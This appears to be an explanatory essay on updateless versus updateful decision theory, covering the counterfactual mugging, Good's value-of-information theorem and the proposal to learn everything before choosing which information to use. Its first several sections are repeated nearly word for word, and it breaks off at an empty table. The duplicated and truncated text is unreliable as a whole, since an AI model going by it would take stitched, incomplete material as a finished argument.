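# Can an agent learn all available information before choosing which to use?

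## Updating, acting on a prior, and the proposal to learn first

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it values. Most of it starts by assuming that the agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be and a value to each outcome, then picks the option with the highest expected value. An option's expected value is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For example, a ticket that pays $10 if a fair coin lands Heads, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value of $5.

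Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities an agent should use in that average after it has learned something. Some hold that it should use its revised beliefs. Others hold that it should carry out whatever plan looked best before it learned. A natural way to avoid choosing between these views is to let the agent learn everything it can and only then decide which information to act on. Much of the dispute depends on whether any agent could do this.

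### Priors, posteriors and policies

A prior is the set of probabilities an agent holds before it receives the information in question. A posterior is the set it holds after taking that information into account, and updating is the step from prior to posterior. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) describes an agent watching someone draw balls from an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the next ball will be red. Its prior for the first draw is 1/2. If that ball is red, four of the remaining nine balls are red, so the agent's posterior for the next draw is 4/9. The labels are relative, since the posterior after one draw is the prior for the next.

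A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every piece of information the agent might receive. "Press the red button if the light is red, the blue button if it is blue" is a policy. With two lights and two buttons there are four policies, and the agent can work out the expected value of each from its prior, before any light comes on. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) uses the name "policy selection" for decision theories that compare policies instead of single acts.

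An agent usually does the same thing whether it compares policies or acts. If matching the light scores best, the best policy includes pressing red on red, and an agent that waits for the light and then picks the best act also presses red. In Dai's urn, the policy with the best expected score is to state, at each draw, the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is the posterior. According to Arbital's short reference entry *Updateless decision theories*, the two methods diverge in a special class of cases called "Newcomblike" problems, where something else in the world, typically a predictor, responds to the way the agent chooses.

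### The counterfactual mugging

The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), where the stakes are $100 against $10,000. Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) makes Heads the losing side and lowers the prize to $1,000, which makes the numbers easier to work with.

A being called Omega, which predicts people's choices and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands Heads, Omega asks the agent for $100 and offers nothing in return. The agent can refuse. If the coin lands Tails, Omega works out whether the agent would have paid on Heads and, if so, gives it $1,000. In Nesov's version, the agent learns of the arrangement only after the toss, so it could not have signed a contract to pay. It will also never meet Omega again, so it has no reason to pay for the sake of its reputation or future dealings.

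| Policy | Heads (probability 1/2) | Tails (probability 1/2) | Expected value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$100 | +$1,000 | $450 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under the prior, the policy of paying has an expected value $450 higher than refusing. If the agent sees Heads and updates, it assigns probability 0 to Tails, so the $1,000 no longer adds to the expected value of paying. Paying is now worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so the agent refuses. Seeing the result changed the agent's probabilities but not its values.

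Paying can be the better policy even if Omega is sometimes wrong. If Omega predicts correctly with probability q, the paying policy is worth 500q − 50 dollars and the refusing policy is worth 500(1 − q) dollars, so paying is worth more whenever q exceeds 0.55.

An *updateful* agent revises its beliefs when it learns something and picks the act with the highest expected value under the new beliefs, so it refuses to pay. An *updateless* agent judges policies by its prior and does what the best one prescribes for the information it has, so it pays even though it knows that the coin landed Heads.

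MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) formalise this contrast in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. Write U for the agent's utility, D for its act, Obs for what it has observed, and D̃ for the rule that links observations to acts. Leaving aside how each theory treats causation, an updateful agent chooses D to maximise E[U | D, Obs], and an updateless agent chooses D̃ to maximise E[U | D̃]. The updateless agent chooses a rule instead of an act and does not condition on its observation, and it needs both changes. An agent that compared whole rules but still conditioned on Heads would find that "pay if asked" costs $100 for certain, and it would refuse to pay, like any updateful agent.

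*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes an algorithm that first calculates the expected utility EU(f) of every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs, without using any input, and stores the best one, f\*. When an input X arrives, the algorithm returns f\*(X). The input greatly affects what the agent does, but plays no part in ranking the mappings.

Ranking complete mappings instead of individual acts can also prevent a coordination failure. The encyclopedia of LessWrong, the discussion forum where much of this theory developed, describes an agent that sees the result of a coin flip and then chooses between $10 and $20. It gets nothing if it would have chosen differently after the other result. An agent that picks each act separately, even by its prior, can settle on $10 because it expects that it would have chosen $10 after the other result. An agent that ranks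 complete mappings chooses $20 in both cases.

An agent who refuses Omega would generally have agreed to pay if asked beforehand, as is often said, but the same entry adds some conditions. An evidential decision theorist, who treats its own choice as evidence about the prediction, will normally agree at any time before it sees the coin. A causal decision theorist, who counts only what its choice brings about, will agree only if asked before Omega scans it. After the scan, it considers the prediction beyond its influence and refuses, even while the coin is still hidden. Either of them might also pay on Heads if it suspects that it is the simulation Omega is running.

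The entry calls this pattern, in which an agent would bind itself in advance to something it will not do when the time comes, dynamic inconsistency. A commenter on Soto's post objected that philosophers use the phrase more narrowly. In their sense, an agent that foresees its own refusal and plans around it is consistent, because it never abandons a plan.

### What each kind of agent gives up

Measured by its prior, the updateful agent gives up the $450. On Heads, the lost prize belongs to a world that did not happen, but similar agents also lose money in the actual world. MacDermott and colleagues discuss a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1,000,000 if a predictor that is right 99% of the time expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. An updateful agent that sees the million takes both boxes, because leaving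 the $1,000 can no longer affect what is in the other box. The predictor foresees this and nearly always leaves the second box empty. The agent's expected payoff is $11,000, compared with $990,010 for an agent that leaves the $1,000 when it sees the million.

This may not show a fault in the agent's reasoning. One defence of standard decision theory is that a rule is not to blame if it leads agents to disaster only when they cannot bind themselves. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this defence has surprising implications elsewhere in decision theory and should be rejected.

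The updateless agent gives up $100 on Heads, and no later event makes up for it. It also keeps acting on its prior, which seems to me the more serious drawback in general.

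## Updating, acting on a prior, and the proposal to learn first

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and values. Most of it starts from an agent that assigns a probability to each way the world might be and a value to each outcome, then picks the option with the highest expected value. An option's expected value is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a ticket that pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value of $5.

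Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities belong in that average once the agent has learned something. Some think the agent should use its revised beliefs, while others think it should carry out whatever plan looked best before it learned. A natural way to avoid this choice is to let the agent learn everything it can and only then decide which information to act on. Much of the dispute depends on whether any agent could do this.

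### Priors, posteriors and policies

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it receives some information. Its posterior is the set it holds after taking that information into account, and updating is the step from one to the other. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) has an agent watch draws from an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the ball will be red. Its prior for the first draw is 1/2. If that ball is red, four of the remaining nine balls are red, so the agent's posterior for the next draw is 4/9. The labels are relative, since the posterior after one draw is the prior for the next.

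A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every piece of information the agent might receive. "Press the red button if the light is red, the blue button if it is blue" is a policy. With two lights and two buttons there are four policies, and the agent can calculate the expected value of each from its prior before either light comes on. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) uses the name "policy selection" for decision theories that compare policies instead of single acts.

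Comparing policies usually leads an agent to the same choice as comparing acts. If matching the light scores best, the best policy has the agent press red when the light is red, and an agent that picks the best act after seeing a red light also presses red. In Dai's urn, the policy with the best expected score is to state, at each draw, the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is the posterior. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, a short reference entry, places the divergence among "Newcomblike" problems, in which something else in the world, typically a predictor, responds to the way the agent chooses.

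### The counterfactual mugging

The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), where the stakes are $100 against $10,000. Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) lowers the prize to $1,000, which is easier to work with, and makes Heads the losing side.

Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people's choices and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If it lands Heads, Omega asks the agent for $100 and offers nothing in return. The agent may refuse. If it lands Tails, Omega predicts whether the agent would have paid on Heads and, if so, gives it $1,000. In Nesov's version, the agent learns of the arrangement only after the toss, so it could not have signed a contract to pay. It will also never meet Omega again, so it has no reason to pay for the sake of its reputation or future dealings.

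| Policy | Heads (probability 1/2) | Tails (probability 1/2) | Expected value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$100 | +$1,000 | $450 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under the prior, paying is the better policy by $450. If the agent then sees Heads, its posterior gives Heads probability 1 and Tails probability 0, so the $1,000 no longer adds to the expected value of paying. Paying is now worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so the agent refuses. Seeing the result changed its probabilities but not its values.

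Paying can be the better policy even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. If its predictions are right with probability q, the policy of paying has an expected value of 500q − 50 dollars and the policy of refusing has an expected value of 500(1 − q) dollars, so paying is better whenever q exceeds 0.55.

An *updateful* agent revises its beliefs when it learns something and picks the act with the highest expected value according to those revised beliefs, so it refuses to pay. An *updateless* agent finds the policy that is best according to its prior, and does what that policy prescribes for the information it has, so it pays even though it knows the coin landed Heads.

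MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) formalise this contrast in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. Let U be the agent's utility, D its act, Obs what it has observed, and D̃ the rule that links observations to acts. Leaving aside how each theory treats causation, an updateful agent chooses D to maximise E[U | D, Obs], and an updateless agent chooses D̃ to maximise E[U | D̃]. To be updateless, an agent must both choose a rule instead of an act and not condition on what it has observed. An agent that compared rules but still conditioned on Heads would find that "pay if asked" costs $100 for certain, and it would refuse, as an updateful agent does.

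*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes an algorithm that first calculates the expected utility EU(f) of every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs, without using any input. It stores the best mapping, f\*, and returns f\*(X) when an input X arrives. The input can greatly affect what the agent does, but it plays no part in ranking the mappings.

An agent can do better by ranking complete mappings from observations to acts than by ranking acts one at a time. The encyclopedia of LessWrong, the discussion forum where much of this theory developed, describes an agent that sees the result of a coin flip and then chooses between $10 and $20. It gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed on the other side. If the agent picks each act separately, even by its prior, it can settle on $10 because it expects that it would also have chosen $10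 on the other side, whereas an agent that ranks whole policies takes the $20.

An agent who refuses Omega would have agreed to pay if asked beforehand. This common claim is roughly right, but the same entry adds some conditions. An evidential decision theorist, who treats its own choice as evidence about the prediction, will normally agree at any time until it sees the coin. A causal decision theorist, who counts only what its choice causes, will agree only if the offer comes before Omega has scanned it. After the scan, it believes it can no longer affect the prediction, so it refuses even before it sees the coin. Either agent might also pay on Heads if it suspects that it is the simulation Omega is running.

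### What each kind of agent gives up

Judged by its prior, the updateful agent gives up the expected $450. On Heads, the prize it loses belongs to a world that did not happen, but updateful agents can also lose money in the actual world. MacDermott and colleagues discuss a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1,000,000 if a predictor with a 99% record expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the second box full. An updateful agent that sees the million takes both boxes, since by then leaving the $1,000 gains it nothing. The predictor foresees this and nearly always leaves the second box empty. The updateful agent's expected payoff is therefore $11,000, against $990,010 for an agent that takes only the second box when it is full.

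This may not show a fault in the agent's reasoning. One defence of standard decision theory holds that a rule is not to blame if it leads agents to disaster only when they cannot bind themselves. Meacham (2009) argues against that defence in *Binding and Its Consequences*.

The updateless agent loses $100 on Heads and is never compensated. Its continued reliance on its prior is probably a more serious problem. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second being, No-mega, who rewards exactly those agents that would have refused Omega. Suppose No-mega also pays $1,000, and the agent's prior gives probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega. The policy of paying Omega is then worth 450(1 − p) dollars and the policy of refusing is worth 1,000p, so paying is better only if p is below 9/29, or about 31%. An updateless agent that started with a higher p will refuse Omega even after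 meeting it, so a poor prior about which beings exist continues to determine its choice despite the new evidence.

Abram Demski's summary in *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (LessWrong) is that updateless decision theory works well in well-defined problems with high prior probability, but in some senses does not learn. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) add in *Embedded Agency* that the theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation it might have to decide about.

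So there is a dilemma. Using information lets an agent fit its acts to its circumstances, and an agent that ignored the colour of the light would often press the wrong button. But an agent can also gain because others, or its counterfactual selves, can rely on its act not depending on certain information. This gain is the strategic benefit. For example, the agent that pays on Heads earns $1,000 for itself on Tails. People can get the same benefit from threats. Thieves tend to avoid someone who is sure to retaliate, according to LessWrong's entry. Once a theft has happened, though, retaliating only adds to the victim's losses, so a victim who reconsiders at that point won't retaliate.

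Soto describes this as a trade-off that an agent faces separately for each piece of information, including mathematical facts it has yet to compute. An agent can update on some facts and not others, so many positions are possible between the two pure types.

### The proposal to learn first

Soto, writing in February 2024, considers and rejects the proposal to "just learn all the information, and then decide which one to use". The proposal is appealing if the trade-off arises separately for each fact, because nothing forces an agent to use what it knows.

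The proposal is a learn-then-select procedure. The agent first gathers all the information it can. It then applies a selection rule, which determines which of that information may affect the act, and chooses an act based on the information the rule allows. In the coloured-lights case, the agent would see red, judge that using the colour does no harm, and press the red button. In the Omega case, it would see Heads, judge that it is better to ignore this fact, and pay. It would gain the strategic benefit of ignoring information where there is one, and fit its acts to its information everywhere else.

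The idea has support from legal practice, where a judge may have to hear a piece of evidence to rule it inadmissible and must then decide the case without it. One reader who replied to Soto, thinking of software, thought that ignoring information was easy and that the only hard part was knowing when to do it. Soto rejects the proposal because the agent's choice of what to use would draw on everything it had learned.

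The proposal to learn first conflates three things. An agent can have a piece of information, it can let its act depend on that information, and other agents can know or work out that its act depends on it.

An agent can have information without acting on it, as the updateless agent that pays on Heads does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, made this point in a reply to Soto. He did not see updatelessness as a refusal to learn, because an updateless agent responds to news in the way its past self would have wanted and so never needs to stay ignorant. He allowed one exception, when another agent punishes it simply for having learned. Soto agreed, and restated the trade-off as whether to let a future act depend on a future piece of information, since more dependence allows better responses but can also let others exploit the agent.

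In the mugging, dependence takes a slightly unusual form because the agent has a choice only on Heads. An evidential updateful agent says it will pay on Heads if asked before it looks at the coin, but says it won't if asked after it has looked and seen Heads. The updateless agent gives the same answer both times.

*Embedded Agency* describes a card game in which a player's losses depend on what another player knows about her. Alice draws a card that is High or Low with equal chance, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is High, under a scoring rule that makes honesty his best strategy, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she has drawn Low, showing the card brings p to 0 and she loses nothing. But Bob reasons well about Alice. If her policy is to show Low cards, he will infer that a hidden card is High and set p to 1, so she will lose a dollar whenever she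 draws High. Her expected loss under that policy is 50 cents. If she never shows a card, p stays at 1/2 and she loses 25 cents every time.

If Bob instead learned nothing from a hidden card and left p at 1/2, Alice could show Low cards at no loss and hide High ones at a loss of 25 cents each. Her expected loss would be 12.5 cents, less than if she hid every card. She would have the same information as before, and her act would depend on it in the same way. That dependence cost her money before only because Bob could infer it.

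"Nothing forces me to use it" is a claim about the first two of these, having information and depending on it, and it is correct about both. However, an agent that plans to look at the coin before deciding whether to pay will receive Omega's $1,000 on Tails only if Omega can predict that the agent would have decided to pay on Heads.

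## When free information helps an agent that updates, and when it hurts

An updateful agent that looks at Omega's coin before it answers loses any chance of the $1,000, even if looking is free. In most decisions, though, free information can't lower what such an agent expects to get. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967. Ahmed and Salow write in *Don't Look Now* that Good was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should make new observations. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies two forerunners of the proof, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

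### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent has to choose one of several acts, and can first find out which of several mutually exclusive results is true. Finding out is free: it takes no money or time, and it leaves the available acts and the value of their outcomes as they were. Let p(e) be the prior probability of result e, and let EU(a | e) be the expected utility of act a by the posterior the agent would have after learning e. If the agent chooses now, it has to pick one act for all results, and the best it can do is

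max over a of Σ p(e) EU(a | e).

If it learns first, it can pick a different act for each result. Before it learns, it values this at

Σ p(e) max over a of EU(a | e).

Good's theorem is that the expected utility of learning first is never lower than that of choosing now. Let a\* be the act that looks best now. The agent can still choose a\* after learning any result e, so the best act given e is worth at least EU(a\* | e). Since this holds for every e, it also holds on average. Learning first is strictly better unless a single act is best whatever the result.

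Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, gives an example with two horses, A and B, that seem equally likely to win tomorrow's race. A bet on either horse wins $1 or loses $2, so its expected value is −$0.50, and the agent does best not to bet, which is worth $0. Rain and sun are equally likely, and horse A has a 3/4 chance of winning if it rains, while horse B has a 3/4 chance if it is sunny. If the agent first listens to an accurate forecast, it will bet on the favoured horse, and that bet has an expected value of 3/4 × $1 − 1/4 × $2 = $0.25. This is true whichever forecast it hears, so listening first is better than choosing now. The agent may still regret listening, because the favoured horse loses a quarter of the time, but the theorem only concerns what the agent can expect beforehand.

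The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is sure that it will update correctly and then act on the result. It also assumes that neither the states of the world nor the payoffs in them depend on whether the agent learns, or on what it would do if it learned something else.

### Agents that might mishandle the evidence

Neth argues that an agent can have good reason to doubt that it will update correctly, even if it always does. His example is Ann, who knows that a fair coin will be flipped twice. She can bet on the second flip, winning $1 or losing $2, or she can decline. The flips are independent, so if she updates correctly she will decline however the first one lands. But Ann thinks there is some probability ε that, after seeing the first flip, she will commit the gambler's fallacy and become 90% confident that the second will differ. She would then take a bet that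 is worth −$0.50 by her present beliefs. Seeing the first flip is therefore worth −ε/2 dollars to her, and she should refuse to look.

Relevant information can also do more harm than good. In Neth's second case, the coin has an unknown bias, and after seeing one Heads, Ann should assign probability 2/3 to another. An even $1 bet on Heads is then worth about 33 cents. If she overreacts, she might instead take a bet that wins $2 or loses $10, which is worth −$2 by the correct posterior. She does better not to look if she thinks the probability that she will overreact is above 1/7. (Neth has her overreact to 90% confidence, but at that level she would value the two bets equally, so the example requires slightly higher confidence.) Neth explains blind grading in the same way. A teacher who knows that a student got an A last time may give that fact too much weight, and can prevent this by not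 looking at the name.

Even an agent that updates perfectly can lose by looking at free information if its observations are inexact. Ahmed and Salow consider a clock with one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings. An agent that glances at it can only narrow the position down to three adjacent ones. The agent can buy a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the position is odd, or a similar ticket for even. Before looking, it does best to buy neither. Suppose the hand is at 53. After a glance, the agent knows only that the position is 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so it buys the "even" ticket and loses. It buys the wrong ticket at every position, so it always loses 60 cents by looking.

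One objection is that an agent that had narrowed the position down to 52, 53 or 54 could work out that the hand must be at 53, since no other position would have left it with exactly those three. Ahmed and Salow reply that the agent may not be able to tell what its evidence is. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent can be in that situation. Good's proof assumes that it can't, because it treats the things an agent might learn as mutually exclusive, but "51, 52 or 53" is compatible with "52, 53 or 54".

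### Agents that do not maximise expected utility

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld wrote in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008) that they knew of only one theory of rational choice on which an agent never pays to avoid free data: Bayesian decision theory with a single prior whose probabilities add up in the usual way, even over infinitely many possibilities.

Free information can easily seem harmful to an agent without a single prior. Suppose the agent has no opinion about a claim X, so it allows X any probability from 0 to 1, and it judges each bet by the lowest expected value in that range. It is offered a bet on a fair coin that wins $3 on Heads and loses $1 on Tails. The bet's expected value is $1 whatever the probability of X, so the agent accepts. Now suppose someone first tells it whether X and "the coin landed Heads" have the same truth value. If they do, Heads becomes as probable as X,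 and if they don't, Heads becomes as probable as X being false. Either way, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1, so the bet's lowest expected value is −$1 and the agent turns it down. It would therefore have paid up to $1 beforehand not to be told.

Attitudes to risk can have a similar effect. Ahmed and Salow use the Allais paradox, in which someone draws a number from 1 to 100 and the agent chooses between two gambles. The payoffs are in millions of dollars.

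| Gamble | Number 1 | Numbers 2–11 | Numbers 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer A to B but also prefer D, which pays a certain million, to C. No expected-utility maximiser can have both preferences, because C and D are just A and B with the same million added for numbers 12–100. Suppose someone with these preferences can learn whether the number is above 11 before choosing. If the number is 11 or lower, A and C become the same gamble, as do B and D, so in at least one of the two choices this person will be willing to take the gamble they now reject. If the number is above 11, they will be indifferent between the two gambles in each choice. By their present standards, learning can't improve the choice where they would switch and may make it worse.

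Many decision theorists count this against such preferences. Ahmed and Salow are less sure, since people who dislike risk might reasonably worry that a little evidence will mislead them. Neth objects that expected-utility maximisers must sometimes refuse free information too, as Ann does.

### When the world responds to the agent

Information can also hurt an agent that updates perfectly, has a single prior and maximises expected utility. Schwarz gives several cases in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. In one, a reliable predictor has put $1 in a black box if it expected the agent to look out of the window, and $2 in a white box if it didn't. Before it decides whether to look, the agent thinks each prediction equally likely. If it is a causal decision theorist, it therefore values the white box at $1 and the black box at 50 cents. It will take the white box if it doesn't look, but if it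 looks, it will conclude that the predictor expected this and take the black box. So it prefers not to look. The harmful evidence is the fact that it looked, so what it would see outside makes no difference.

Dziurosz-Serafinowicz calls such an act of learning symptomatic, meaning that it is evidence about states of the world that it doesn't cause. Evidential decision theory has trouble with these cases too. Schwarz imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent is offered a look inside the closed box, which may hold $1,000,000. The predictor has also considered how the agent would respond to this offer. An evidential decision theorist that doesn't look will take only the closed box and can expect the million. If it looks, it will take both boxes whatever it sees, so it can expect to find the closed box empty.

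Good's formula gives a very different answer here. An agent convinced that it will refuse to look is nearly certain that the closed box is full. The formula keeps that probability fixed when calculating the value of looking and adds the $1,000 from the other box, for a total close to $1,001,000. But if the agent looked, the closed box would almost certainly be empty.

An agent would do better if it could settle its later choices in advance. *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory* (Maher 1990) shows that causal decision theory can recommend against making free observations, but never when the agent can control its future choices.

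### Looking at Omega's coin

A variant of the counterfactual mugging lets the agent choose whether to look at the coin before answering. Omega tosses the coin, covers it, and asks, "Will you pay $100 if this is Heads?" It holds the agent to its answer. On Tails, Omega still pays only an agent that would have said yes on Heads.

An agent that hasn't looked at the coin gives the same answer whichever side is up, so Omega can wait to hear it. If the agent has looked and seen Tails, Omega has to work out what it would have said on seeing Heads.

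| What the updateful agent does | Heads | Tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes without looking | −$100 | +$1,000 | $450 |
| Says no without looking | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Looks, then answers | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the agent looks and sees Heads, it says no, as in the original case. It therefore gets nothing if the coin lands Tails, whatever it would say on seeing Tails, so it would pay up to $450 to keep the coin covered. Causal and evidential decision theorists agree about this, because in this version the agent decides whether to look before Omega decides whether to pay.

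Good's formula would instead give looking a value of $500, the average of $0 for saying no on Heads and $1,000 for saying yes on Tails. That is $50 better than answering without looking, since the agent seems to keep the prize and avoid the payment. But the formula wrongly assumes that a yes on Tails is worth $1,000 whether or not the agent has looked. Once the agent has looked, the payoff on Tails depends on what it would have done on Heads. Redefining the states to include Omega's verdict on the agent doesn't help, because the probability of a favourable verdict would then depend on whether the agent looks.

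The updateful agent loses the $450 because of how it would use what it saw. Omega doesn't charge for looking, and an agent that would say yes on Heads anyway could look and still expect $450. Wheeler reports a piece of Bayesian lore according to which every apparent exception to Good's principle hides a cost of learning. One could call the lost $450 a cost, but looking alone doesn't cause it. Ann's problem is different, because she could look safely if she were sure of reasoning well, whereas the updateful agent is sure that it will reason correctly from Heads to a refusal. The loss also doesn't require an opponent who knows what the agent has seen, as it often does in games, since Omega only has to know how the agent would answer.

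Looking at the coin can also be useful for something else. Suppose a bystander offers the agent $B for naming the side that is up. If the agent doesn't look, it can say yes to Omega and guess, which is worth 450 + B/2 dollars in expectation. If it looks, it is sure of the $B but gets nothing from Omega. An updateful agent will therefore look only if B is more than 900. An agent that could use what it saw to answer the bystander, and still say yes to Omega on Heads, would expect 450 + B dollars, which is always more than the updateful agent expects. Choosing a policy by the prior is one way to get this result.

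## The argument that choosing afterwards leaves the dilemma in place

A learn-then-select procedure is meant to get the same result without tying the agent to its prior. The agent would look at Omega's coin, use what it saw to answer the bystander, and ignore it when Omega asks for $100. Soto replied briefly that if the agent's way of deciding which information to use depends on everything it has learned, it has already lost the strategic benefit. If its way of deciding doesn't depend on what it has learned, the agent is simply updateless and, he adds, makes no use of the information.

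Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Any learn-then-select procedure amounts to a policy, because it ends in some act for each piece of information the agent might receive.
2. The agent chooses its selection rule by some standard of expected value.
3. That standard uses either the agent's posterior or its prior.
4. If it uses the posterior, the agent acts as an updateful agent would.
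5. If it uses the prior, the agent acts as an updateless agent would.

If all five are true, an agent gains no third option by learning everything before it chooses.

### From a procedure to a policy, and from a policy to a standard

The first premise is hard to deny. Suppose the agent learns i. Its selection rule picks out the part of i it is allowed to use, and the agent chooses an act, a(i), based on that part. However long the agent deliberates, the procedure takes i as input and returns a(i), so an agent that looked up a(i) in a list would behave the same way. This also covers an agent that decides partly at random because, as MacDermott and colleagues note, one can model such an agent by letting it observe a source of randomness before it decides.

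Every agent has a policy in this sense, so this is not a criticism of the procedure. But it means the proposal adds no policies to those an agent could already have chosen from. Any advantage would have to come from how the agent chooses a policy.

An agent could have a selection rule without ever choosing it. Some people retaliate even when it harms them, without working out whether they will gain overall, and Soto regards this human taste for retribution as a local form of updatelessness. The second premise is false of such people. But their example doesn't help anyone who wants to know which selection rule an agent should have, or a programmer who has to write one.

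The reader who told Soto that ignoring information was easy also suggested acting on a piece of information if that helps, and otherwise acting as if you didn't know it. In the mugging, whether using the result helps depends on which probabilities the agent uses. Once the coin has landed Heads, using the result is $100 better than ignoring it by the agent's posterior, but by its prior, a policy of ignoring Heads is $450 better than a policy of using it. The agent can't apply the reader's rule until it knows which of these comparisons to make.

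### Four ways to use or ignore the coin

The agent can use or ignore either result of Omega's coin flip, so it has four selection rules to choose from. If it uses a result, it does whatever is best by its posterior, and if it ignores a result, it acts as it would have without learning it. When the coin lands Heads, using the result means refusing to pay. Ignoring it means paying, because an agent that didn't know how the coin had landed would agree to pay. When the coin lands Tails, the agent has nothing to decide, so it makes no difference whether it uses the result.

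| On Heads | On Tails | Value by the prior | Value after seeing Heads | Value after seeing Tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Use | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Use | Ignore | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Ignore | Use | $450 | −$100 | $1,000 |
| Ignore | Ignore | $450 | −$100 | $1,000 |

The value by the prior is the average of the two values to its right. An agent that ranks the rules by its prior chooses one that ignores Heads. An agent that first sees Heads and then ranks the rules by its posterior chooses one that uses Heads, and it refuses to pay. Unlike an ordinary updateful agent, it has considered ignoring the coin, but it ends up with the same $0.

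On Tails, a rule that ignores Heads is now worth $1,000, so the agent would be glad to have it. Adopting it at this point doesn't help, because Omega pays according to what the agent would have done on Heads, and there it would have ranked the rules by the Heads column.

The choice of updateful theory makes little difference. With the two transparent boxes, MacDermott and colleagues find that causal and evidential decision theorists both take the extra $1,000, while an updateless version of causal decision theory would leave it. An updateful agent may still pay Omega if it suspects that it is the simulation, but then its posterior already favours paying, so a selection rule would not change its choice.

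An agent can also lose money in the actual world by ranking rules this way. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes an AI system that trades on the stock market and a researcher who can predict what it will do. The researcher has written a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the system pays $100 million within a day. The researcher is very averse to risk and will release the virus only if the system is almost sure to pay.

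Suppose the system learns that the virus is out and then decides whether to use this fact. Under its posterior, using the fact saves at least $50 million, so the system pays. The researcher can foresee this and therefore releases the virus. If the system had ranked its selection rules by what it believed before the release, it would have chosen to refuse, and the researcher would not have released the virus.

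### Acting on information under a rule chosen by the prior

Soto's claim that an updateless agent makes no use of its information is too strong. In the coloured-lights case, suppose each light is equally likely to come on and the agent wins $1 for pressing the button that matches it. By the agent's prior, the policy of pressing the matching button is worth $1, always pressing the same button is worth 50 cents, and always pressing the wrong button is worth nothing. The agent can settle on the matching policy before either light comes on, and the colour will still determine which button it presses.

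When a reader raised this example, Soto agreed that an updateless agent can decide, from its prior, to respond to what it learns. But it can't later change its mind about which way of responding is best.

His original wording makes more sense under a definition he gave two days later, in a post on partly updateless agents. It says that an agent updates on a fact if some of its acts would have differed had the fact been different. An agent that presses red when the colour is red therefore updates on the colour, and a completely updateless agent does the same thing whatever happens. The button-pressing agent can still be fully updateless under the definition in terms of priors and policies.

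The other half of the objection, that an agent loses the strategic benefit if its selection depends on what it has learned, is also too strong. Suppose Omega asks for $100 on Tails too. It still gives $1,000 on Tails to any agent that would have paid on Heads, even if the agent refuses to pay on Tails. An agent that didn't know the result would pay, because always paying is worth an expected $400 under the prior and always refusing is worth nothing. The four selection rules now lead to four different policies.

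| On Heads | On Tails | What the agent does | Value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Use | Refuses on both | $0 |
| Use | Ignore | Refuses on Heads, pays on Tails | −$50 |
| Ignore | Use | Pays on Heads, refuses on Tails | $450 |
| Ignore | Ignore | Pays on both | $400 |

The best rule is to ignore Heads and use Tails. An agent that follows it looks at the coin to decide whether to use the result, and still gets Omega's $1,000 on Tails. An agent that ranks the rules by its posterior refuses whichever way the coin lands and gets nothing. The coin can affect which information either agent uses, but it affects only the second agent's ranking of the rules.

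The dilemma is therefore better described as a choice between ranking selection rules by the agent's posterior and ranking them by its prior. Using the posterior gives up the strategic benefit wherever the two favour different rules. Using the prior keeps that benefit but leaves the agent bound by any errors in the prior.

It doesn't matter when the agent does the ranking. An updateless agent can work out its policy after it has seen Heads, as long as it still gives each side probability 1/2. An agent that fixes its selection rule before it looks will use the prior anyway, since it has no other probabilities yet. In either case, the agent has to compare complete rules, as in the choice between $10 and $20.

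### States of belief between the prior and the posterior

The third premise is false as stated, because an agent can update on some facts and not on others. Take No-mega, who rewards agents that would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent's prior gives each being probability 1/2, and No-mega pays its $1,000 however the coin lands. The agent then meets Omega, sees Heads, and is asked for $100. Whether it pays depends on which of two facts it updates on: that it has met Omega, and that the coin landed Heads.

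| Updates on | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
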